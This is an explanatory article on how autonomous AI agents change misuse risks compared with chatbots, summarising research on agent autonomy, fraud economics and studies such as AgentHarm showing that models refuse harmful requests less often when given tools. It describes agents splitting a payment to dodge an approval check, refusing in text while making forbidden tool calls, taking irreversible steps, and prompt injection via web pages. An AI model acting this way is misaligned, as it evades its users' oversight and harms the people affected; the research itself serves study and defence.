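# Misuse of autonomous AI agents compared with harmful chatbot content

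## What is the difference between a chatbot and an autonomous agent?

A language model is an AI system trained to continue text. Most people know it as a chatbot, which answers a question and then does nothing until the person types again. A language agent, or autonomous agent, is the same kind of model connected to software that can browse the web, send messages, run code or spend money. A person gives it a goal, and it works towards that goal in a series of steps with little or no further instruction. Companies sell both, often in one product, and people with harmful aims can try to use either.

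*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 commercial agents, points out that chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on what the model wrote. An agent can take the harmful action directly.

### One task, done both ways

Take a conference: two days, 150 people, a fixed budget, a date eight months away.

An organiser using a chatbot asks for a checklist and gets one. She asks for a letter to possible venues, copies it into her email, looks up the addresses and sends it. When a hall replies that it has no free dates in June, she has to paste the reply into the conversation before the chatbot can use it. The chatbot may save her many hours of drafting, but she still has to do everything outside the conversation herself.

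With an agent, she writes down the goal, the budget and the date once, and connects her mailbox, her calendar, a web browser and perhaps a payment card. The work then runs as a loop:

1. The model receives the goal and a list of the available tools, and writes a plan: venue first, then speakers, then registration.
2. It writes a tool call, which is a structured output that makes software do something. The first might be a web search for halls that seat 150.
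3. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model has to continue.
4. The model continues from that longer text with another tool call (an email to three halls, say), a change of plan or a question for the organiser.

The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished, the agent reaches a preset limit or the organiser stops it. The full sequence of steps is called a trajectory, and a conference could require thousands of steps. Because each result feeds into the next step, an agent can recover when something goes wrong. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, written when such products were new, describes an agent that is planning a holiday and finds the best flight full, so it has to try another airline. Silvio Savarese, a chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told the magazine that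 an agent must be able to adapt in this way.

Throughout the loop, the model only writes text. The scaffold, the software around the model, turns that text into searches, emails and payments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists memory, web browsers and a computer interface among the tools a scaffold can supply. Memory matters on a long job because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The scaffold saves notes to a file (one speaker declined in March, the caterer needs numbers by May) and gives them back to the model when they become relevant.

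A scaffold can also start sub-agents, which are further copies of the model with narrower jobs. Perhaps one follows up with speakers and another compares hotel prices, and each returns its results to a main agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its Claude models, many of the most sophisticated agents of 2025 ran as a single conversation, whereas multi-agent systems now operate for hours on their own. In such a system, the "user" who instructs an agent may be another piece of software.

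No definition of an agent is generally accepted. Anthropic counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Staufer and colleagues are stricter, including a product in their index only if it can accept a high-level goal, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, handle vague requests across a range of tasks, and change things on a computer as well as read them. A chatbot that looks up a fact on the web before it answers would arguably meet Anthropic's definition but fail the last of these requirements. Staufer and colleagues also warn that verbs such as "pursue" and "choose", when applied to agents, are shorthand for computation and don't imply human-like intention.

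### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent does between one human decision and the next. Engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea, and the familiar levels of driving automation follow the same idea. For language agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. They illustrated the scale with a request for research on the economics of generative AI. The conference would go like this:

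| Level | The organiser's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans everything and asks for help with single pieces, such as a draft letter or a comparison of two quotes. |
| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent share a plan and divide the work. She can edit or take over any part of it. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her preferences. She can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
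| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it cannot proceed alone, or before actions that need her consent, such as signing the venue contract. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent runs for days or weeks with no approvals. She can read its log and switch it off. |

The same model with the same tools could fit in any row. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to ask before every action, while a weak one may run unattended on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from the range of actions open to an agent. A program that does sums in the background all day, using only a calculator, is highly autonomous but has a very narrow range of actions.

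In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) instead classify systems by how much the model controls the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model selects tools and determines whether the program continues, and at the top level it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risk to people grows as users give up control, and that developers should not build systems at the top level.

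Products on the market cover most of the range of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues placed chat-first assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Some browser agents gave users little chance to step in once a task had begun. Business platforms were split between setup and use, because a person sets up the agent in detail, but an event such as a new email can then trigger it with nobody watching. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, however, holds that most agents are not fully autonomous. Part of the disagreement comes from the scales, since an agent that nobody can steer during a task may still start only when a person asks.

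Anthropic measured how much of this freedom people grant its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the product asks for approval of each action. New users switched to automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In a wider sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures cover one company's traffic and predate the newest models, and a Claude model did the classifying.

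Because autonomy depends on the set-up, "chatbot" and "agent" describe ways of running a model rather than kinds of model. Nearly all of the 30 products in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which also power the best-known chatbots. In ChatGPT, the same chat window is used for everything from answering questions (level 1) to taking actions on websites (level 4), and Staufer and colleagues observe that users may not anticipate which requests will trigger real actions.

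### Content risk and agentic misuse

The two settings create two categories of risk. Content risk is the risk that a model's text or images will give someone the information to do harm, or persuade or incite them to do it. Agentic misuse is a person's deliberate use of an agent to carry out part or all of a harmful project. Suppose a swindler advertises a fake conference to collect registration fees. If a chatbot writes the brochure, it has supplied harmful content, but the swindler still has to find the victims and deal with them. If an agent also handles the correspondence and bookings, that is agentic misuse. The categories overlap, since an agent that posts propaganda produces content and acts on it in the same step.

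A model refuses a request when it declines because the request is harmful. A model that is unable to do the harmful task also leaves it undone, so refusal and inability can look the same in a test score. Inability is much less reassuring, because the next model may well have the missing skill. Refusal also depends on the setting, and researchers have recorded lower refusal rates when models have tools.

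Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the other means available. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual way to measure it, an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others with, for example, only the internet. If 20 in 100 succeeded with a search engine and 30 in 100 with a model, the uplift would be ten percentage points. The comparison is harder to set up for agents because someone who hands over the whole job may contribute almost nothing to it. The fair baseline could then be hired help or existing software instead of the same person working alone.

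### Misuse, accident and misbehaviour

Agents can also do harm that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, in which someone uses a system to cause harm on purpose, from malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. A further distinction within malfunction is useful, between a plain error and conduct that goes against clear instructions. The conference can supply an example of each:

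- Misuse: the swindler has an agent sell places at the event that does not exist.
- Accident: an honest organiser writes the date as 6/7, and the agent pays a deposit for 6 July when she meant 7 June.
- Misbehaviour: the organiser requires her approval for any payment above £500, and the agent splits a £900 bill in two so that neither half triggers the check.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem may do nothing for another. A request to confirm each payment gives the honest organiser a chance to catch the wrong date, but the swindler will simply click "yes". Feng and colleagues make a related point about safety tests, which often check whether an agent can complete a risky task entirely alone. They argue that an agent that would succeed after one simple approval from its user is nearly as risky as one that needs no approval.

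Real cases can mix the types. An agent carrying out a fraud may cause damage that the swindler neither requested nor foresaw. Outsiders can also hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. In 2025 security researchers found that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, could treat hidden instructions on a malicious web page as commands. The attacker intends the harm in such a case, but the agent's user is the victim. Users have also deliberately misused agents, and Anthropic lists cyber espionage among the purposes for which people have deployed them.

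### What agents can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take a person and measures the longest tasks a model can complete. In February 2026 Anthropic cited METR's estimate that the model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figure describes the difficulty of the task, and the agent may need far less time to finish it.

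Progress has been fastest where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The same update found clear weaknesses on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A harmful project would probably involve both kinds of work, so a time horizon measured on lawful and mostly technical tasks is only a rough guide to how far an agent would get with one.

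Developers' records of everyday use show similar unevenness. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates for research tasks that its staff give to agents. Agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

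## How does carrying out many steps change what a malicious user can do?

The swindler in the last section's example sells places at a conference that doesn't exist. To make money he needs a believable website, a list of people who might attend, answers to their questions, a way to take payment and a way to get the money out of reach before anyone complains. If any of these is missing, he earns nothing.

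Economists and security researchers both describe multi-step work as a chain. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a theory of how companies use AI, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat production as a sequence of steps, all of which a firm must complete to get any output. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) divide a cyber intrusion into stages and look for bottlenecks, the stages that take an attacker the most time, effort or knowledge, or that are hardest to repeat against many targets. Help changes little at an easy stage, but at a bottleneck it can determine whether the project happens at all.

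### What holds a harmful project back

Most bottlenecks come from a shortage of knowledge, skill, labour, coordination, money or physical access. Chatbots and agents ease different shortages:

| Limit | In the conference fraud | What a chatbot changes | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowing how real events advertise and register people | Explains it in minutes | The same |
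| Skill | Building a site that works and writing letters that convince | Supplies drafts and instructions, which the swindler has to put to use | Does the work itself, as far as its ability goes |
| Labour | Answering hundreds of people for months | Shortens each reply, but he still handles every one | Can handle most of the correspondence |
| Coordination | Keeping names, promises and payments consistent | Very little | Keeps records and divides the work among sub-agents |
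| Money | Paying for advertising and accounts | Very little | Saves wages but adds computing costs, and he still needs funds to start |
| Physical access | Appearing in person when a bank or venue insists | Nothing | Nothing, though it might find a person to go |

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a change from harmful knowledge to harmful operations. However, the last column of the table depends on the set-up. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that an agent can act on a malicious instruction only if it has a suitable tool, such as one that sends email or cryptocurrency.

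An agent's advantage comes partly from needing fewer checks. In Demirer and colleagues' theory, a person who uses AI for one isolated step has to check the output before moving on, but when AI carries out several neighbouring steps in a row, the person checks only the end result. If each check takes the swindler five minutes, checking thirty steps separately takes him two and a half hours, while checking one unbroken chain of thirty takes five minutes. It can even be worthwhile to leave the AI a step that a person would do better, because taking it back would break the chain and add another check. The drawback of checking only the end result is a greater chance that something went wrong along the way.

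Demirer and colleagues studied lawful work and found that the steps people give to AI tend to be consecutive. Giving AI a series of consecutive steps may suit some frauds even better, since a scammer who writes to thousands of strangers loses little if a few of the messages are absurd. Mistakes are riskier for an intruder inside a company's network.

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two ways AI can help attackers. Capability uplift eases a shortage of knowledge or skill, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift eases a shortage of labour or coordination, which lets attackers carry out more attacks, faster. In early 2025 the researchers judged that AI mainly increased speed and scale. But the model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of their 50 security challenges, and models have improved so much since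 then that the judgement may no longer hold.

### Reliability over a long chain

Three calculations show how the number of steps matters. Their numbers are invented.

Suppose the conference fraud takes 30 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If every step has to succeed and the steps succeed or fail independently, the fraud succeeds with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If the agent gets two independent tries at each step, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The fraud then succeeds with probability 0.9975³⁰, or about 93%.

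Small improvements in accuracy on a single step have a similar effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps a model can complete with a chance of success *s* as ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is its accuracy on each step. For a 50% chance of success, 95% accuracy allows 13 steps, 99% allows about 69 and 99.9% allows nearly 700. A test of single answers would show a difference of less than five percentage points between the weakest and strongest of these models, but the strongest could carry out a project about 50 times as long. This is one reason why it is hard to predict what a model could do as an agent from its record as a chatbot.

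Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early data on software tasks fitted fairly well with a model in which each agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for every minute the task would take a person. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's own analysis, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a wider gap, with the 80% tasks only a sixth to a quarter as long.

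Real agents depart from this arithmetic partly because their second tries are seldom independent. An agent that fails because it lacks a skill will probably fail again. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports other researchers' finding that when METR ran a model several times on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If a second try rescued only half of the failed steps in the example, the project would succeed about 47% of the time instead of 93%.

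A retry also requires the agent to notice the failure and be able to undo it. Someone who has grown suspicious of the conference may stop replying, so the agent can't tell what went wrong or try again with that person. Fraud often involves unclear feedback and information the agent has to seek out. METR's analysis found that newer agents still struggled in both situations, although they were much better at adapting after a mistake.

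Accuracy may also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier answers and found that the model then made more errors itself, though models that reason before answering largely avoided this. Zhao gave two openly available models the same opening steps in a shorter and a longer task. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on those steps in the longer task, and the largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists they had to read.

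In 2026, Ord abandoned the constant failure rate and concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curves behind this conclusion can't establish it. If tasks differ in difficulty, agents fail early on the hard ones, while the easy ones keep the average success rate up at greater lengths. The failure rate can therefore appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. It is still uncertain whether the later steps of a long harmful project would be easier or harder for an agent than the early ones.

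### How much labour an agent can replace

If the fraud takes 100 hours of work and an agent does 85 of them at no cost, people need only 15 hours for the same output, so output per person rises by a factor of 100/15, or about 6.7. In general, automating a share *a* of the labour multiplies output per person by at most 1/(1 − *a*). A faster agent can't raise this limit, because the human part of the work still takes just as long.

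If half of a plan is physical work, an agent can at most double its speed, even by doing the rest instantly. The same limit would apply to a violent group whose plans depend on people, places and materials. The assumption that an agent does 85% of the work is plausible for operations carried out entirely on computers, since it falls within the 80% to 90% that Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite for an espionage campaign in 2025.

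Romance-baiting fraud offers rare evidence of how criminals divide their work. Staff befriend strangers online over weeks or months, then steer them into fake investments. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, many of whom traffickers had forced into the work. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% handled first contact and trust-building, which consist largely of scripted text conversations. The other 13% extracted and laundered the money, ran the technology and managed everyone else. If agents took over all the scripted chat, output per person could rise by a factor of at most about 7.7 (1/0.13).

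Several things could keep the gain below that. Agents cost money to run, and Gressel and colleagues' informants named cost as the main barrier, because trafficked labour was still cheaper. Supervision also takes time. In the invented example, ten hours of checking would raise the human work to 25 hours and cut the gain from nearly sevenfold to fourfold. Insiders also expected people to keep handling the final stage, in which a senior staff member talks the victim into paying, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

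The gain could also exceed the ceiling if an agent did the work better than the people it replaced, since the formula counts only hours. Gressel and colleagues tested this with 22 volunteers, who chatted for a week with a person and a language agent, believing both were human. Each partner then asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Volunteers agreed to 46% of the agent's requests and 18% of the person's. The study was small, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who may have been less persuasive than experienced fraudsters. Still, a difference of that size would matter more to a fraud operation than saving many hours of work.

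Physical and other human tasks are therefore weak links that limit the value of automating everything else. Jones (2026) makes this argument about economic growth in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and warns about misuse that weak links may speed up AI's risks even as they slow its benefits, because the systems people depend on have weak links too. An offender has to complete every step of an attack but may need to damage only one part of such a system to make it fail.

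### More steps, more chances to be caught

Long projects give defenders more opportunities to intervene. Suppose each of the 30 steps carries a 2% chance that a bank, a website or a suspicious victim notices something and stops the fraud. The chance of getting through unnoticed is the product of the chances at each step, as in *Defense in Depth* (2019), a mathematical study of layered security. That product is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the chance of detection is about 45%. Even the agent with two independent tries at every step, which finished 93% of its projects, would then finish only about half.

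Retrying can help an attacker succeed, but each attempt also risks detection. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models intruders who learn from their attempts, so a defence they have beaten once never stops them again. In Lohn's example, a network has 15 defences, each taking about 20 attempts to beat, and every attempt carries a 5% chance of detection. The chance that even one of 100,000 such intruders gets through unnoticed is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate would cut that chance to about one in a hundred million, whereas doubling the number of intruders would only about double it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues use this result to argue that governments and companies should prioritise detection.

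A constant chance of detection is a simplification. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021), an analysis of tests on security products, found large differences between stages of an attack. One defender had no chance of stopping an intruder after the sixth stage. Another had an 8% chance at the seventh stage and 42% at the eighth. An average would hide this difference between defenders, which strongly affects an attacker's chance of success.

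Detecting one project also probably affects the chance of detecting the others. If the swindler runs a hundred fake conferences at once, somebody will almost certainly notice one of them. That discovery could expose all hundred if they share something such as a bank account, but the other 99 might keep running if their accounts are separate.

Harmful intent can be hard to see in any single step, because a friendly message or an invoice looks much the same in a fraud as in honest business. The purpose may become clear only from the full sequence of steps, which might not be visible to any one company. The 2% in the example could therefore be far too high for a reviewer who sees one message and far too low for one who sees the entire correspondence.

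### Speed, scale, cost and adaptation

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to change cyberattacks in four ways, by making them faster, more numerous, cheaper and more adaptable.

The argument that agents will speed up attacks is strongest for the preparation stage. Researching a well-defended target and building the tools for an attack can take people months, and agents could shorten this by working quickly and in parallel. Defenders who rely on human analysts would then have less time to respond. Lohn is more cautious, because scanning a network and copying files are already automatic, and a deceptive email still has to wait for a person to open it. Some intruders also work slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms. In fraud, too, an agent can reply in seconds, but if trust takes weeks to build, it will mostly help a swindler deceive more people at once.

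Attackers have usually had to choose between scale and sophistication. One person can send a million identical emails but can keep up only a few convincing fake friendships. An agent could tailor its approach to each of thousands of people, though the number of suitable victims is still finite. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think computing power may therefore replace human attention as the main constraint on skilled attacks.

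Rodriguez and colleagues see cheaper attacks as the main risk. Sophisticated attacks have been rare partly because expert time is expensive, and they argue that AI could sharply reduce the cost of the stages that used to keep poorly funded attackers out. They propose tracking these costs as economists track inflation, by repeatedly pricing a fixed basket of typical attacks. However, a fall in the average cost could be misleading if the stage that limits attackers stays as expensive as before.

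A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, tries the same thing everywhere, so a defence that stops one copy generally stops them all. Agents can vary their approach, so one attempt may succeed where another failed. Lohn models such attempts with the formula *L* = 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)ᴺ, where *L* is the chance of at least one breach, *p* the chance that a single defence fails, *n* the number of defences and *N* the number of independent attempts. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, at least one of five attackers would get through about 0.1% of the time. *L* grows with *N*, but each extra defence multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 0.43, so seventeen more would offset a millionfold increase in attempts.

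That is encouraging for a large organisation, provided the extra defences are independent of one another. A person who receives a friendly message may have only a spam filter, a bank's fraud checks and their own suspicion, and cannot realistically add 17 more layers. Layered defence may therefore mostly benefit institutions, while individuals remain exposed to adaptable fraud.

### Do agents only automate what criminals can already buy?

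A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that agents make much difference, because criminals have long been able to hire others for the parts they can't do themselves. Sellers on underground forums offer ready-made scripts, stolen accounts and access to hacked computers, an arrangement that researchers call cybercrime as a service. One of Gressel and colleagues' informants had heard that a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200. If skill and labour are already for sale, an agent's uplift is only its improvement over existing services.

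Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, provide the best test of this objection. They selected 97,895 AI-related discussion threads, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, from a collection of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and channels. They read about 3,200 of the threads closely and later added material up to July 2026. Their findings largely support the sceptic on skill. Technical skill was seldom the bottleneck to begin with. Novices got little from AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts, while people who could already program saved some time.

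Labour is different, because agents might do the "boring" work of administration, handling customers and turning proceeds into cash, which Hughes and colleagues describe as a key barrier to growth. The clearest uses of AI were in schemes that already relied on bulk automation and earned little from each target, such as networks of fake social media accounts, websites that exist only to collect advertising money and some romance scams. Until the end of 2025 there was almost no discussion of using agents to run the logistics of cybercrime. In 2026 some forum users discussed agents, mostly for dull administrative tasks and for running fake accounts.

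Hughes and colleagues imagine two futures. In the more modest one, "vibercrime", AI assistants help people write code but the criminal economy keeps its structure. In the more extreme "Stand-Alone Complex", sellers offer software that lets one person do the work of a whole criminal gang. The researchers saw traces of both, in far more mundane forms. They also saw that as more people automated the same schemes, each earned less, and some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to AI companions.

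Unlike the hired criminals it might fully replace, an agent doesn't need wages or a building that police can raid. Gressel and colleagues list resilience against raids among the reasons fraud syndicates might automate. An agent may also be available to someone with no criminal contacts. It would then add little for an established gang that already buys what it needs, but more for a newcomer who doesn't know whom to pay or trust.

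Forum posts can't show how common such newcomers are. Hughes and colleagues studied open forums, which professional groups and people working alone may avoid. They argue that any real breakthrough would have produced guides and products for sale there. This argument is persuasive for specialised criminal tools but weaker for general-purpose agents. When forum users asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others generally told them to use the mainstream companies' agents, so no market for criminal versions developed. Someone who misuses an ordinary subscription may have no reason to visit a forum.

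## Does a model that refuses in chat also refuse when it can act?

A mainstream agent may immediately refuse a request to run a fake conference, because developers train their models to refuse such requests. Most of that training and subsequent testing has involved conversation, in which a model can only produce text. Since 2024, researchers have also given models similar harmful requests with and without tools. They have usually found that models refuse less often when they can act, by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 80.

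### Why AgentHarm scores completed work

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) was an influential early test from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute. It contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Variants with less detail, or with a hint about which tool to use first, bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight tools, usually in a set order, so the agent has to carry information from one step to the next. The tools are simulated, so the email tool returns a confirmation but sends nothing.

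The test records whether the agent refuses, but its main measure is a harm score, the share of a checklist that the agent completes. Checklist items might include sending a message to the right address or paying with the right card. A refusal rate alone could mislead, because an agent sometimes carries out several steps before it refuses, and an agent that never refuses may still lack the skill to finish anything. Each task therefore has a harmless version with similar steps (an order for a forged passport becomes a report of a lost one), which shows how well the agent works when it has no reason to refuse.

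The results for two models, both long since replaced, show why the extra measure is useful. GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the tasks and scored 90.1% on the rest, almost the same as its score on the harmless versions of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 93.9% and scored only 40.6% on the rest. If its refusals had failed, its lack of skill would still have prevented much of the harm, which was not true of GPT-4o.

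Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested four models on chat versions of most of the tasks, rewritten as requests for text that needed no tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions and 50.0% of the agent versions, and three Claude models each refused about seven percentage points more often in chat. The comparison is loose because asking a model to write something differs from asking it to do something in more ways than the presence of tools. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on 250 harmful tasks across four realistic websites and also found them fairly compliant, with GPT-4o completing 34.7% of the tasks.

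### One request, with and without tools

Later experiments keep the request the same and change its context. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues at KU Leuven gave AgentHarm's requests to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They started with an ordinary chat, then added a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that encouraged the model to use tools but supplied none. Next, they made the tools visible but told the model to answer in prose. Finally, they told it to carry out the request with the tools.

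The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Chat | Tools visible, prose requested | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
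| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

Every model refused less often with tools, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The system prompt made little difference on its own. Visible tools accounted for 23% to 62% of each model's total drop, even when the model was told to reply in prose. That share rose to 35% to 88% when the system prompt still contained a general instruction to call tools. In several models, then, the instruction to act mattered at least as much as the visible tools.

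Refusal rates in chat were also a poor guide to refusal rates with tools. Seven of the eight models refused at least 89% of the requests in chat, but with tools the same seven refused anywhere from 10% to 79%. Model size doesn't explain the differences either, since the refusal rate fell far less for the larger Llama than for the smaller one, but fell more for the larger Qwen.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly large drop in refusals for Llama 3.1 8B on a different set of requests. The model refused 58% of them in chat, but 3% when the input also contained an agent's role, instructions for using tools and a description of each tool. This result covers only one small model from 2024. The paper's next experiment, which tested what in the agent's input causes the drop, covered three models and is more informative.

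### How often a chat refusal carries over

An overall rate doesn't show whether the requests a model refuses in chat are the same ones it refuses as an agent. To find out, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a matching version with tools. They ran them on five open-weight models and used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or left out a required approval. Their main measure looks only at requests that the model refused in chat:

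conditional rate = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B has the highest rate of unsafe tool calls on requests that it refuses in chat, at 52%. Out of 100 harmful requests, it refuses 75 in chat but makes an unsafe call on 39 of those 75 when it has tools. It also makes an unsafe call on about 15 of the 25 requests that it doesn't refuse in chat, or 60%. Because the two rates are close, a chat refusal is a poor predictor of what this model will do with tools.

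Llama-3.1-70B refuses almost the same number in chat, 76 out of 100. Only about 17 of those (23%) lead to an unsafe call, compared with roughly half of the other 24. Its chat refusals are therefore some evidence of how it will act, but not a guarantee.

Across the five models, the conditional rate ranged from 10% to 52%, and the rate over all harmful requests ranged from 11% to 54%. Command R 7B had the lowest rates, partly because it made few tool calls of any kind. It called tools for only 40% of the harmless requests and 11% of the harmful ones, and every call it made for a harmful request was unsafe.

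### Refusing and acting in the same run

Agents can also refuse a request in words while still making the tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six more capable models for this: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They placed the models in simulated workplaces in six fields, such as pharmaceuticals and employment, and requested information that the tools could reach but the user had no right to see. In a typical case, the agent declines to share patient records in its final message but has already queried them.

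Cartagena and Teixeira compared text and tool calls from the same run and had no separate chat condition, so their study measures inconsistency within an agent, not the difference between an agent and a chatbot. Five of the seven scenarios in each field also used wording designed to get around refusals, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for plain requests.

Even when system prompts told the model to check that each action was authorised and to protect personal data, 219 runs, about 5% of the total, combined a refusal in the text with a forbidden call. Among runs with a text refusal under those prompts, the share with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. When the system prompt instead encouraged the model to use its tools, GPT-5.2 refused in its text in 266 runs, which someone monitoring only its messages would have counted as safe, but it made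 a forbidden call in 211 of them.

An agent makes its calls before it writes the final message, so it may refuse only after it has acted. If it fetches records, finds that they are confidential and declines to pass them on, the user doesn't get the data, though the query itself may already break the rules. If the agent has already made a payment or sent an email, refusing afterwards doesn't stop it.

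Agents also fail to hold back when the user is honest. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline or query the other, for instance because the instructions conflict. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents took an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight, and only then reported that they couldn't proceed. Liu and colleagues found that the ability to hold back at the right moment was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks.

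### Why tools weaken refusal

A model might refuse less often when it has tools because it no longer detects that the request is harmful, or it might detect the harm and comply anyway. Researchers can test both explanations in open-weight models, where they can read the numbers the model computes as it processes a request.

Researchers average these numbers over many harmful requests and subtract the average over many harmless ones. The result, *r*, is a direction inside the model that points from "harmless" towards "harmful". If a new request produces the numbers *h*, its harm score is its position along that direction, *h*·*r*/|*r*|. Researchers then measure how often a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

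Rodríguez and colleagues at Leuven built such a score from chat requests and applied it to requests with tools. It ranked 76% to 91% of the pairs correctly, depending on the model, so most of the information about harm was still present when tools were added.

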